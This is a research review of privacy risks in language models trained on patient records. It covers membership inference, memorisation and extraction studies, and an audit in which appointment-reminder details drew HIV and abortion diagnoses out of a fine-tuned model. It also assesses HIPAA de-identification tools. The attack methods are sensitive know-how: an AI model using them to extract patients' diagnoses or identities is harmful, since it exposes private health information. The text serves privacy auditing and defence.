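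With 128 reference models for each target, LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. On models trained for one pass over the recommended amount of data for their size, its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend as models grew. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference. Since attacks that use less compute are unlikely to do better, this is good evidence that membership in a huge web dataset is hard to detect when a model trains on it only once, at least for models of up to a billion parameters.

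The attack's AUC against a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one pass through the training data to 0.797 after ten. Training a smaller model on half the data twice, instead of all the data once, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Hospital models are usually trained under conditions closer to these, and Lehman's main model made about 29 passes through its notes. This probably explains much of the gap between the near-chance results on web text and Mireshghallah's AUC of 0.900.

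The attack was also unreliable for individual texts. For many, the chance of correctly recognising that they were in the training data was close to 50% and changed with the order in which the model processed its data. Longer texts and those processed late in training tended to be easier to recognise. An attack with an AUC well above 0.5 can therefore still be close to random guessing for a particular person.

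### Models fine-tuned on health records

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about patients' records. They took 10,000 question–answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from its evaluation data, all based on de-identified hospital records. The loss test had an AUC of 0.539 and correctly identified 1.46% of the training pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

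The researchers also tested an attacker who does not have the exact text. They had ChatGPT reword each pair while keeping the medical facts, and averaged the loss over up to three versions. The AUC was 0.540, so rewording did not weaken the attack, but the attack was barely better than chance even with the exact text. Tests that focus on the least predictable tokens reached an AUC of at most 0.549.

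Nemecek and colleagues describe this as partial resistance, but they used no reference models. On Lehman's BERT, adding a reference model turned an unimpressive loss test into a strong one, so Llemr might look much less resistant if tested the same way. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) gives some idea of how much such a comparison can help. Its test compares two models' probabilities at selected tokens. On small Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on a medical dataset called Asclepius, it reached AUCs of about 0.73, five or six points higher than the best rival, a plain ratio test.

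### Membership and extraction

Hayes and colleagues found no link between how easily a text's membership can be detected and how easily the text can be extracted, although the GPT-2 sampling attack had used simple membership tests to pick out memorised passages. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were members. Given the first 50 tokens of the most extractable of these, an attacker would still need over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of obtaining the next 50.

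Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether better membership tests help an attacker who has the beginning of a training text and wants the rest. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages that each occurred once in the Pile, generated 20 continuations of each, and used various tests to choose the one most likely to be the original. Choosing the continuation with the highest probability was right for 50.8% of passages, and the best alternative was right for 51.0%. The improvement was just as small for other models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

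About half of the chosen continuations were wrong, and membership tests were more useful for deciding whether to believe them. The best test compared a continuation's probability after the true opening with its probability alone, since a memorised ending should depend heavily on its opening, whereas a stock phrase is likely anywhere. This test separated right from wrong continuations with an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.826 for the plain probability. At a 5% false-positive rate, it confirmed 40.9% of the correct continuations, while the plain probability confirmed 37.2%. The dataset's creators had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract, so false results would probably be more common in a real attack.

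The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails with LoRA, planting 1,000 emails containing phone numbers once each and others up to five times. Given the text before the number, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 33.5% of the numbers planted once and Qwen2.5 1.5B reproduced 44.8%. With five copies, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. The models' raw probabilities distinguished correct numbers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.906 and 0.913. Some numbers may also have occurred in other emails from the same people, which would inflate the single-copy rates. Even so, these rates are far above the 1.5% of training passages that Ilić and colleagues could detect in GPT-2 after LoRA. The models and data differ, but a developer who took a weak membership test result to mean that LoRA had made a model safe could still release one that reproduces phone numbers.

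## Audits of generative models trained on patient records

Membership tests require text from a patient's record. An auditor of a generative model can instead prompt it with a description of the patient that an outsider could write, then compare the note it generates with the patient's real notes. Lehman and colleagues tried something similar with BERT and recovered almost nothing. In June 2026, Ronaghi and colleagues reported trying this approach with a modern autoregressive model. A patient's name helped the attacker very little, but the details on an appointment reminder were enough to recover some patients' HIV status.

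The notes came from the American Family Cohort, a collection of US primary-care records. They covered visits to 192 small family practices in 44 states between 2019 and 2025, with about 14 notes per patient and a billion tokens in all. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on the notes for three passes without removing the identifiers.

### Six levels of knowledge

The researchers wrote prompts for six attackers and tested each on six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. The table gives the AUC for patients in the training data.

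| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus the name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus the name and some medications | A pharmacist or carer | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, provider, practice location | Billing staff, a relative, anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
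| The appointment details, plus the main complaint | Someone with a leaked piece of the note | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus the doctor's account of the illness | Someone with a longer piece | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The model continued each prompt for up to 1,000 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers then measured how much of the output was copied and whether it disclosed the diagnosis.

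A token counted as copied if it fell within a run of at least 30 tokens that also occurred in that patient's training notes. On average, 4.8% of a generated note was copied when the prompt contained only public facts, and 85.6% was copied with the longest prompt. The largest increase came when the prompt included appointment details, and 95.9% of the notes generated at that stage contained at least one copied run. These notes drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's real notes, although the prompt described only the latest visit, and 28.7% of the copied passages joined text from several notes. The details in a reminder for one visit could therefore elicit text from notes on other visits.

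Counting copied text misses some disclosures, because a note can reveal that a patient has HIV by listing their drugs without repeating any sentence from the record. The researchers had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, read each generated note and judge whether it attributed the diagnosis to the patient. A person checked 300 of these judgements and found that GPT-5 had missed no disclosures, but that 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly where it had relied on symptoms alone. The researchers then reviewed all 1,084 positive verdicts based only on symptoms and reversed 890 of them. The figures in the table include these corrections.

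The attacker with the appointment details knows a date of birth and a visit date, which identify a patient more precisely than a name does. The notes in this collection also open with the visit date, provider and location, so an attacker who types these details in the right order reproduces the start of the patient's latest note without having seen it. The three weaker prompts ended with "patient note:" instead. The study did not vary content and layout separately, so it does not show how much each contributed to the rise from 0.59 to 0.74. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, copying the layout of the training data raised the attacker's success without adding any facts about the person.

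Diagnosis recovery did not improve when the attacker also had part of the note, even though the model copied more text. This may be because the researchers excluded patients whose complaint or account of the illness mentioned the diagnosis, since the prompt would have revealed it. The remaining patients had last seen the doctor about something else, and a model continuing a note about a sore knee is less likely to mention an abortion.

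### Matched patients outside the training data

To separate memorisation from guesswork, Ronaghi and colleagues selected 400 patients for each diagnosis. Half were in the training data and half were not, and about 100 patients in each half had the diagnosis. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes.

The average difference in AUC between patients in the training data and those outside it was 0.000 with public facts, 0.020 with the name added, and 0.024 with the medications as well. It rose to 0.223 with the appointment details. Patients in the training data then had an average AUC of 0.739, so the average for the others must have been about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Nearly all of the attack's success with appointment details therefore depended on a patient's notes being in the training data. The difference was largest for HIV (0.32) and abortion (0.29).

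The matching was weakest for HIV, where patients inside and outside the training data differed in sex by 0.43 standard deviations. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the result, since the abortion groups were almost perfectly matched on sex and showed nearly as large a difference in results.

### From a test score to a prediction about one patient

The AUCs are calculated only from generated notes that mention the diagnosis. With the appointment details, 76 of the 200 notes for the abortion group did so, and 62 of the 200 for the HIV group. Because each note gives only a yes or a no, the AUC is the average of the share of patients with the diagnosis who are correctly identified and the share of patients without it who are correctly ruled out. The published figures for abortion imply that the notes were correct for 58 of 64 patients with the diagnosis and 11 of 12 without it, which gives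 an AUC of 0.91.

If an attacker assumes that patients whose generated notes don't mention a diagnosis don't have it, the attack identifies 58 of the 101 patients with an abortion on record and about 31 of the 91 with HIV. The AUC over all 200 patients falls to about 0.78 for abortion and 0.67 for HIV. The attack is therefore much better at confirming a diagnosis than at ruling one out.

A positive prediction is weaker evidence when the diagnosis is rarer. The PPV for abortion was 0.98, or 49 correct positives for each false one, in a test group where 50.5% of patients had an abortion on record. The attack was therefore about 48 times as likely to flag a patient with an abortion on record as a patient without one. Only 7.79% of patients in the training data had one. If the error rates stay the same, the attack would make about four correct positive predictions for each false one at that prevalence,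 and the PPV would fall to about 0.80.

That is still a serious disclosure, because it raises an attacker's estimate from about one in 13 to four in five. But the error rate is based on a single false positive. The 95% confidence interval for the PPV was 0.91 to 1.00, and a PPV of 0.91 in the test group would correspond to only 0.46 in the training data.

The training data are not typical of family practice either, since every patient in them had at least one of the six diagnoses. In the records of an ordinary practice, each diagnosis would probably be rarer and a larger share of the positives would be false. An attacker also may not know whether the target's notes were in the training data, and if they were not, the model's output about the target is only a guess.

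### Template text and patient-specific text

Much of a clinical note is standard wording, such as lists of normal findings ("negative for chest pain, shortness of breath") that software or the doctor inserts. The same list may appear in thousands of notes. A test that counts any run of 30 matching tokens does not distinguish such a list from a description of someone's miscarriage.

Ronaghi and colleagues sorted the copied text by content and by how many patients shared it. They wrote rules to recognise template text, such as section headings, lists of absent symptoms and lines recording when someone last reviewed the chart. To see how many patients shared each copied passage, they searched the whole training set for it. In a check of 200 classified passages, the rules were right for all 100 marked as template text and 94 of the 100 marked as clinically revealing.

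With the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, compared with about 87.5% in the review of systems, where a doctor asks about symptoms in each of the body's systems. In the history of the present illness and the past medical history, most of the copied text was revealing and occurred in only one patient's notes. Overall, 45.0% of the copied passages occurred in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in those of more than 8,000 patients.

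The 95.9% figure overstates the harm. A generated note counts towards it if it contains one run of 30 matching tokens, and that run could be a list of symptoms the patient doesn't have. The copying figures also include no comparison with the matched patients, since they cover only people in the training data. The increase in AUC for the sensitive diagnoses is better evidence of a privacy risk.

Text that many patients share can still be harmful, however. "Major depressive disorder" may appear in thousands of records, but it discloses something about Ellen Marsh if the model writes it in a note when given her name and date of birth. Repetition within one patient's file may also make memorisation more likely. Doctors often copy text from one visit's notes to the next, and 37.5% of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

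### How far the family-practice result extends

The audited model was overfitted. Its loss on held-out notes was lowest after the first pass through the training data, at 0.409, and rose to 0.447 after the third, while its training loss fell from 0.192 to 0.112. Ronaghi and colleagues reported leakage only for the model from the third pass. Stopping after the first pass would probably have reduced leakage, but the study does not show by how much.

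The notes also contained real names and dates, which a hospital would normally remove before sharing data. Without them, the model could not have learned to link a name and date of birth to a record, although an attacker might still recognise a patient from other details. The results therefore probably overstate the risk from a model trained on de-identified notes.

The model in the family-practice audit had also not been trained to follow instructions or chat. Chat training might discourage a model from continuing notes word for word, as it did with ChatGPT, or make it more willing to answer a direct question about a patient. Furukawa and Oprea's results show that a question-and-answer format does not prevent leaks, though their success rates were much lower. The family-practice audit covered one model, one collection of notes and one training procedure. It is presented as evidence that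 such leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### Attackers who hold the start of a note

Most audits of medical models assume that the attacker already has some of the text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a training document and let them write up to 500 more tokens. They counted a document as memorised if the output shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the original. Their Yale-led study, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026.

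One of the models was Me-LLaMA, a version of Meta's Llama 2 further pre-trained on medical papers and hospital notes, including MIMIC-III. Given 50 tokens of a MIMIC-III note, the 13-billion-parameter Me-LLaMA reproduced a run of 30 tokens for 15.32% of notes, compared with 0.10% for the original Llama 2. The Llama 2 model was smaller, with 7 billion parameters, but size alone is very unlikely to explain a 150-fold gap. For runs of 50 tokens, the figures were 5.41% and 0.02%.

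The MIMIC-III notes are de-identified, so this copying does not reveal who the patients were. Some of it may be template text. The researchers examined 400 passages that another medical model had copied from clinical guidelines and found that 192 were the same disclaimer. They did not sort the copied hospital text this way.

They conclude that medical models memorise far more than general ones, for which they cite a rate of about 0.1%, and suggest that medical text is more uniform than web text. But the 0.1% comes from attacks that sampled text without using prompts from the training data, and general models such as GPT-Neo have reproduced far more when given such prompts. The comparison with Llama 2 on the same notes is much stronger evidence of how much memorisation the medical training added.

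### Fine-tuning on Yale inpatient records

For a more realistic test of private data, Li and colleagues used the records of 13,000 people admitted through the emergency department of the Yale New Haven Health System between 2014 and 2024. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 of these records to suggest diagnoses from the history of the illness and the laboratory results. The models were Meta's Llama 3 and Med-Llama-3, a version with continued pre-training on medical text. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3's first suggestion on test patients from 48.6% to 54.8%.

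The table gives the share of training records for which each model reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens, before and after fine-tuning.

| Tokens of the record in the prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Med-Llama-3, before | Med-Llama-3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 3.89% | 0.06% | 7.53% |
| 200 | 0.69% | 17.26% | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 300 | 4.17% | 23.82% | 5.18% | 25.88% |
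| 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

The models that had not been trained on the records still matched 7% to 9% of them with the longest prompts, probably because records repeat text and a model can copy it from the prompt. The difference between the columns therefore measures memorisation better than the later figure alone.

The fine-tuned Llama 3 also reproduced 3,192 pieces of PHI across 10,000 outputs, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The researchers found them with an automatic detector and checked each one against the patient's record. The total is hard to interpret as a measure of leakage about patients. The researchers' example of a name is a doctor's signature on a report, so some of the names may not be patients' names. They also counted PHI only for the fine-tuned model, so there is no baseline for how many dates and ages a model would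 get right by copying from the prompt or guessing.

They then read 200 of the outputs that overlapped most clearly with the original records and found another 128 sensitive details. The detector should have caught 30 of these, but 23 of the 30 were the patient's sex, which is not one of the 18 identifiers listed in HIPAA. The other 98 were outside the usual definition of PHI, so a detector built to find names and dates will miss them. They included 32 statements about who had given the medical history, such as a daughter, 29 laboratory or clinical findings, and 19 histories of drug, alcohol or tobacco use. Some of these details matter much more than others. Because the team selected the outputs for overlap, the 98 details do not mean that half of all outputs contain sensitive information.

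Med-Llama-3's memorisation rate rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, well before the model began to overfit. Its held-out loss kept falling and its accuracy kept improving until the seventh pass, when the model reproduced runs of 30 tokens for 7.53% of records. By the tenth pass, it did so for 11.61%. Stopping at the best held-out loss would have prevented only the increase after the seventh pass.

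Later fine-tuning does not reliably remove memorised data, either. The researchers fine-tuned Meditron-7B, another medical model based on Llama 2, to answer exam questions, then retested it on the clinical guidelines from its earlier training. The share of guidelines from which it reproduced 50 tokens fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. They did not repeat this test with patient notes, but a hospital should not assume that training a model for a new task will erase the data it memorised earlier.

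### A leaked paragraph and an appointment reminder

The Yale attacker starts with much more medical information than the attacker with the appointment details. A 50-token extract from the history of an illness usually gives the reason for the admission, and 500 tokens is about a page of the record. An appointment reminder contains almost no medical information, so everything the model adds about the patient's health is new. The 30.52% of records that Med-Llama-3 partly reproduced may therefore be less worrying than a family-practice model that discloses about a third of HIV diagnoses in response to five administrative details.

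The gap between the two attackers may be narrower in practice, because notes often begin with administrative details. If a hospital's notes begin with the patient's name, the date and the ward, an attacker can write the first 50 tokens without a leaked document. Li and colleagues' records began with the history of the illness, so their test did not measure this risk. An auditor should find out what the first lines of the training notes contain and who else knows that information.

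### Names that appear only in the inputs

When a hospital fine-tunes a model to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries, patients' names appear only in the inputs, so a developer might expect the model to ignore them.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using 26,306 German discharge summaries from an orthopaedic department in Munich. They gave the fine-tuned model the 50 tokens before a name in a summary and took its most likely continuation. The strict measure counted only the right name as a success, while a looser one counted any name that appeared in the data. The table shows some of their models before and after fine-tuning.

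| Model | Right name, before | Right name, after | Any name in the data, before | Any name in the data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 1,940 | 1,604 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 7 | 3,272 | 9,185 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 945 | 4,803 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 1,781 | 5,469 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 40 | 1,183 | 1,437 |

Fine-tuning would have given an attacker almost no help in finding the right name. The larger models produced more right names, but they already did so before seeing the summaries, and fine-tuning lowered the number. The looser count rose for most models, up to fivefold, but it includes repetitions. Llama 3.1 8B produced 5,469 names, of which only 310 were different, compared with 1,002 different names before fine-tuning. The count also includes correct guesses, since a model that has read thousands of German summaries will produce common German surnames.

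The best evidence that the models retained something is that the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B assigned the names in the summaries a much higher probability than the original model did. Some of this increase could come from learning where names belong in a summary, which would make any name more probable there. Testing names from summaries outside the training data would have separated the two effects. The study suggests that keeping names out of the outputs does not guarantee that a model will learn nothing about them, though the attacks rarely recovered a particular patient's name.

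Repetition mattered less than in other studies. How often a name occurred in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. None of the four defences they tested eliminated the leakage.

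### Models of coded health records

Hospitals also store records as sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results. A model can learn to predict the next code in a patient's history, just as GPT-2 predicts the next token. Researchers use these models to forecast illness and to generate artificial patient records that they can share more freely than real ones. The data contain no names, so an attacker has to recognise the patient from other facts, such as a rare diagnosis.

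The 2025 study *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* proposed six tests for such models and tried them on EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. In the main test, the researchers had the model predict a sensitive diagnosis from a patient's age or the first codes of the patient's record, after removing any codes that directly concerned the diagnosis. The table gives the AUC for three kinds of diagnosis.

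| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The scores rise with prompt length, but they alone do not show memorisation, because a good doctor could also infer a lot from 50 codes. For example, when one patient's codes included a very low count of CD8 immune cells, the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations, which is a sensible medical inference. The table has no matched group of patients from outside the training data, so it can't distinguish such inferences from recall.

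Researchers have proposed testing for memorisation by changing one personal detail and checking whether the model's prediction stays the same. If a model predicts hepatitis C for a patient aged 52, and also for the same codes with an age of 50 or 55, it is probably relying on a general pattern. If the prediction disappears when the age changes by a year, the model may have memorised that patient. In the cases they describe, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern.

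Deciding which predictions are suspicious also takes judgement. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls. The study counts this as a failure because nothing in the prompt indicated alcohol. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, and a doctor might have asked about it.

In other tests, classifiers trained on the model's embeddings predicted the sensitive diagnoses no better than chance, and a membership test barely distinguished training patients from other patients. The generated histories that most resembled real ones consisted mainly of routine laboratory tests with normal results, the coded equivalent of template text.

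Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT worked on both this study and the family-practice audit. According to Ouyang, in *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk*, she said there is very little risk of harm if an attacker must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, because an attacker with such detailed records has little to gain. By this standard, the result with 50 codes matters less than the near-chance result with age alone. The exception is a patient with a rare condition, whom an attacker might identify from a few codes.

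### Random labels for patients

Developers of models that generate artificial records usually publish some evidence that their models protect privacy, but the evidence is hard to compare. In a November 2026 paper, Stibbe and colleagues examined four prominent generators: PromptEHR, HALO, CEHR-GPT and RawMed. All four developers reported a membership inference test, but each used a different one. PromptEHR's test trained a classifier on a second model's predictions. HALO's labelled the half of the records closest to the generated ones as members. CEHR-GPT's ignored the order of events and applied a fixed distance threshold, while RawMed's compared records position by position. A good score on one test does not show how the model would do on another.

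One proposed audit adds a canary to the end of every patient's record. The canary is a random label, A or B, with equal numbers of each, and the auditor checks whether the model favours the correct label for each patient. To check that the test works, a small GPT-2-style model was deliberately overfitted to the records of 1,000 patients. It favoured the correct label for almost all of them and did no better than chance on patients it had not seen.

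In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) then applied the test to a model of the same design, with 49.5 million parameters, trained on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. The AUC for recovering the labels was 0.512 early in training and 0.549 when the held-out loss was lowest, compared with 0.500 for patients outside the training data. With so many patients, the difference is far too consistent to be chance, but it is small. The share of patients for whom the model gave the right label a probability above 55% was only 3.6 percentage points higher than the share for whom it gave the wrong label a probability that high.

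They also tested for a real diagnosis, using a model trained without the labels. They chose 300 training patients and 300 others with depression on record, and prompted the model with the shortest opening of each history that no training patient's record would match by coincidence. The model generated 20 continuations for each patient. At the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. For patients without depression, the figures were 11.0% and 12.0%. The model was slightly better than chance at predicting who had depression, but no better for people whose records it had trained on.

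In a third test, the model had to reproduce 100 codes from the middle of a patient's record. It did better with more context, but its accuracy for training patients was never more than 0.7 percentage points higher than for other patients.

These results are more reassuring than those from the family-practice notes, but the two audits are not directly comparable. The coded-record model is about 180 times smaller than Qwen3.5-9B, and its data contain no names, dates of birth or free text. Stibbe and colleagues also point out that their short prompts contain little clinical information, and that a depression diagnosis may come after the 1,000 tokens the model was allowed to generate. The model could also have memorised a few patients' records well without this showing in averages over hundreds of patients.

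## Removing identifiers and duplicates before training

The model in the family-practice audit was trained on notes that still contained patients' names and dates. A hospital that plans to release a model can remove such details before training. It can also remove repeated passages, which models memorise most readily.

### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify health information, which the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, explains in its guidance.

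The first method, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier that concern the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household. They include names, phone numbers, email addresses, social security numbers, medical record numbers, places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The last item on the list covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. For example, removing the name is not enough if a note describes the patient as a former president of the state university.

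Under the second route, Expert Determination, someone with statistical expertise judges that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and documents the analysis. HHS sets no numerical threshold for this risk. Some experts certify data only for a limited period, because technology and the available public records change.

Data that pass either test are no longer PHI, so HIPAA no longer restricts their use. The attacker with the appointment reminder relied on five details in the prompt. Safe Harbor would have removed four of them from the training notes: the patient's name, date of birth, visit date and practice location. The doctor's name could have stayed, because HHS does not require hospitals to remove the names of their staff.

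eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the online text of the regulation, also provides for a "limited data set". This omits names and record numbers but can keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. It is still PHI, so the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone. A model trained on such data could learn to link a date of birth and a visit date to a record, so it would be riskier to release than one trained on Safe Harbor data.

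### How well tools find identifiers

Names are easy to remove from a database column, but in a doctor's notes someone has to find them first, and people do this unreliably. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a test in which 14 clinicians each looked for identifiers in 130 notes. Their recall (the share of identifiers they found) ranged from 63% to 94%.

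The oldest automatic tools for removing identifiers use lists of names and patterns, such as the usual layout of a phone number. Later ones train a model like BERT to label each token as part of an identifier or not. The newest approach asks a large language model to rewrite a note with the identifiers masked. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers.

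| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| General-purpose name finder plus patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed, a model trained to find personal details | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 96.0% | 88.3% |

Even at 96% recall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, or about two per note. At that rate, a dataset as large as the family-practice audit (378,035 notes) would still contain about 800,000 identifiers. Not all identifiers are equally dangerous, and 61 of the 211 were specific to the hospital, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a building. When the researchers added such categories to the prompt, the model missed only 13 of these instead of 61, but precision dropped from 88% to 81% because it also removed more medical content.

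The human annotators also missed identifiers. The language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert checked 49 of them and confirmed that all 49 were PHI. Published recall figures therefore depend on how thorough the reference labels were.

Removal rates also depend on the notes and on what counts as an identifier. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 MIMIC-III discharge summaries and reached 99% recall on other summaries from the same collection. The rule-based tool pyDeid found only 68% of identifiers in their test, although its developers had reported up to 95%. *Morpheus* (2026) points out that a 99.2% removal rate reported for German letters covered only patient details such as name, date of birth and address. That rate excluded dates of care and names of institutions,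 which made up 254 of the 271 identifiers left in *Morpheus*'s own test on Greek text.

Speed matters as well. In Zambare and colleagues' test, the fastest BERT model processed 2,446 words a second and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model about 10. On similar hardware, a billion tokens, or perhaps 750 million words, would take the BERT model about three and a half days and the Llama model more than two years.

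### Whose names the tools miss

Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, tested whether de-identification tools miss some patients' names more often than others. They took 100 discharge notes, filled in names from 16 sets that differed by gender, race, popularity and decade, and ran nine tools on the resulting 16,000 notes. Most tools had statistically significant gaps in performance on most of these dimensions. On average, they recognised rare names of White people better than more common names of Asian people. They also tended to miss names that are ordinary English words, and names whose apparent gender did not match the rest of the note. Fine-tuning two of the tools on clinical text with more varied names narrowed the gaps.

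An average miss rate doesn't show how risk is distributed among patients. Suppose a tool misses 4% of name mentions at random, and a patient's file mentions her name 28 times. The chance that at least one mention survives is 68%. In practice, a tool that fails to recognise a name in one note will probably fail in the next, so a few patients may account for nearly all the surviving mentions while most have none. Those few patients' names would appear in the training data often enough for a model to memorise them.

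### Deleting names or replacing them

Deletion replaces an identifier with a blank or a label such as "[NAME]". Pseudonymisation replaces it with a realistic substitute, which helps to hide any identifiers the tool missed. A reader who sees "Ellen" in a note where every other name is "[NAME]" knows that it is real, but can't easily pick it out if the other names are invented. At 96% recall, about one name in 25 would be real. Stanford's hospital system, described in *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020), uses substitutes for this reason.

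Replacing patients' names with substitutes gives weaker protection against an attacker who already has a name. If the tool misses a mention of Ellen Marsh, the substitutes elsewhere in the data do not disguise it from someone who prompts the model with her name. Substitution may also lead a model trained on the notes to attribute a patient's illness to someone else, if the tool happens to choose a real person's name as the replacement.

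Trials have found little loss of accuracy from removing identifiers. *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2022) compared three versions of a Swedish BERT whose pre-training was continued on hospital text. One version trained on text from which a tool had deleted every sentence containing sensitive details, another on text with substitutes for those details, and a third on the original text. On six clinical tasks, neither de-identified version did worse than the third. Poor tools can do more damage. The general-purpose name finder in the Texas test raised 7,832 false alarms because it mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts for names.

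The privacy benefit is harder to measure. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, removing names before training made little difference, but the attack barely worked even when the names were left in. A fair test would run a strong attack on two versions of the same model, one trained on identifiable notes and one on de-identified notes. The family-practice audit tested only the first. The evidence is clearer for membership inference. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) reports that removing identifiers did not protect notes against it, and Vakili and Dalianis later got a similar result when they tested changing the names.

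### What scrubbed notes still reveal

Even a tool that removed every identifier would leave the rest of the note, which may be enough to narrow down who the patient is. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that says a patient is pregnant and loves dressage. After the date of birth and ZIP code are removed, a reader can still infer that she is a woman of childbearing age who probably lives in a wealthy area.

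One study used 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, to test whether a model could infer personal facts from notes stripped of identifiers. The researchers removed the identifiers with Philter, a standard tool, and fine-tuned BERT on the notes of 80% of the patients to predict six facts: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and whether the insurance was public or private. They tested the models on patients held back from training.

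The models predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy. The AUC for predicting a patient's borough was 0.78 from scrubbed notes, 0.83 from notes with the identifiers left in, and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone. So scrubbing removed only a small part of the information in the notes about where a patient lived.

To go from these predictions to a person, the researchers searched a database for patients who matched the likeliest values and picked one match at random. If the group of matches contains the right patient with probability P, and has |Ω| members, the chance of success is

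P(re-identification) = P × 1/|Ω|

For example, a group of 150 people that contains the right patient half the time gives a 0.33% chance of identifying that patient. The best setting in the experiment reached 0.34%, about 37 times the best result from always guessing the most common values (0.0091%). At that rate, an attack on a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV would identify about 170 patients.

The test conditions strongly favored the attacker. The researchers trained on labeled notes from the same hospital and assumed that the attacker's database covered every patient. The database also listed the year and month of each note, which a voter register would not. Someone searching a list of the whole city would have to choose among much larger groups of people. This also weakens the paper's extrapolation to more than 800,000 Americans, because the success rate depends on how many people the attacker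 has to search. An attacker who is right about once in 290 guesses also does not know which guess is correct.

Jiang and colleagues answer that real attackers could narrow down the group further by searching social media or using AI agents. That is plausible, especially for patients with rare conditions, but they did not test it. Palacios and colleagues cite an older case that needed no language model. Washington State had published hospital records without names or addresses, and someone matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their records.

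### Is the 18-item list still worth having?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that removing everything on the list of identifiers does not make a note anonymous. A longer list would not solve the problem, because the text that makes a note medically useful also carries information about the patient. They recommend stricter access controls for riskier data, telling patients that de-identification only reduces risk, and treating models trained on de-identified notes as cautiously as the notes themselves.

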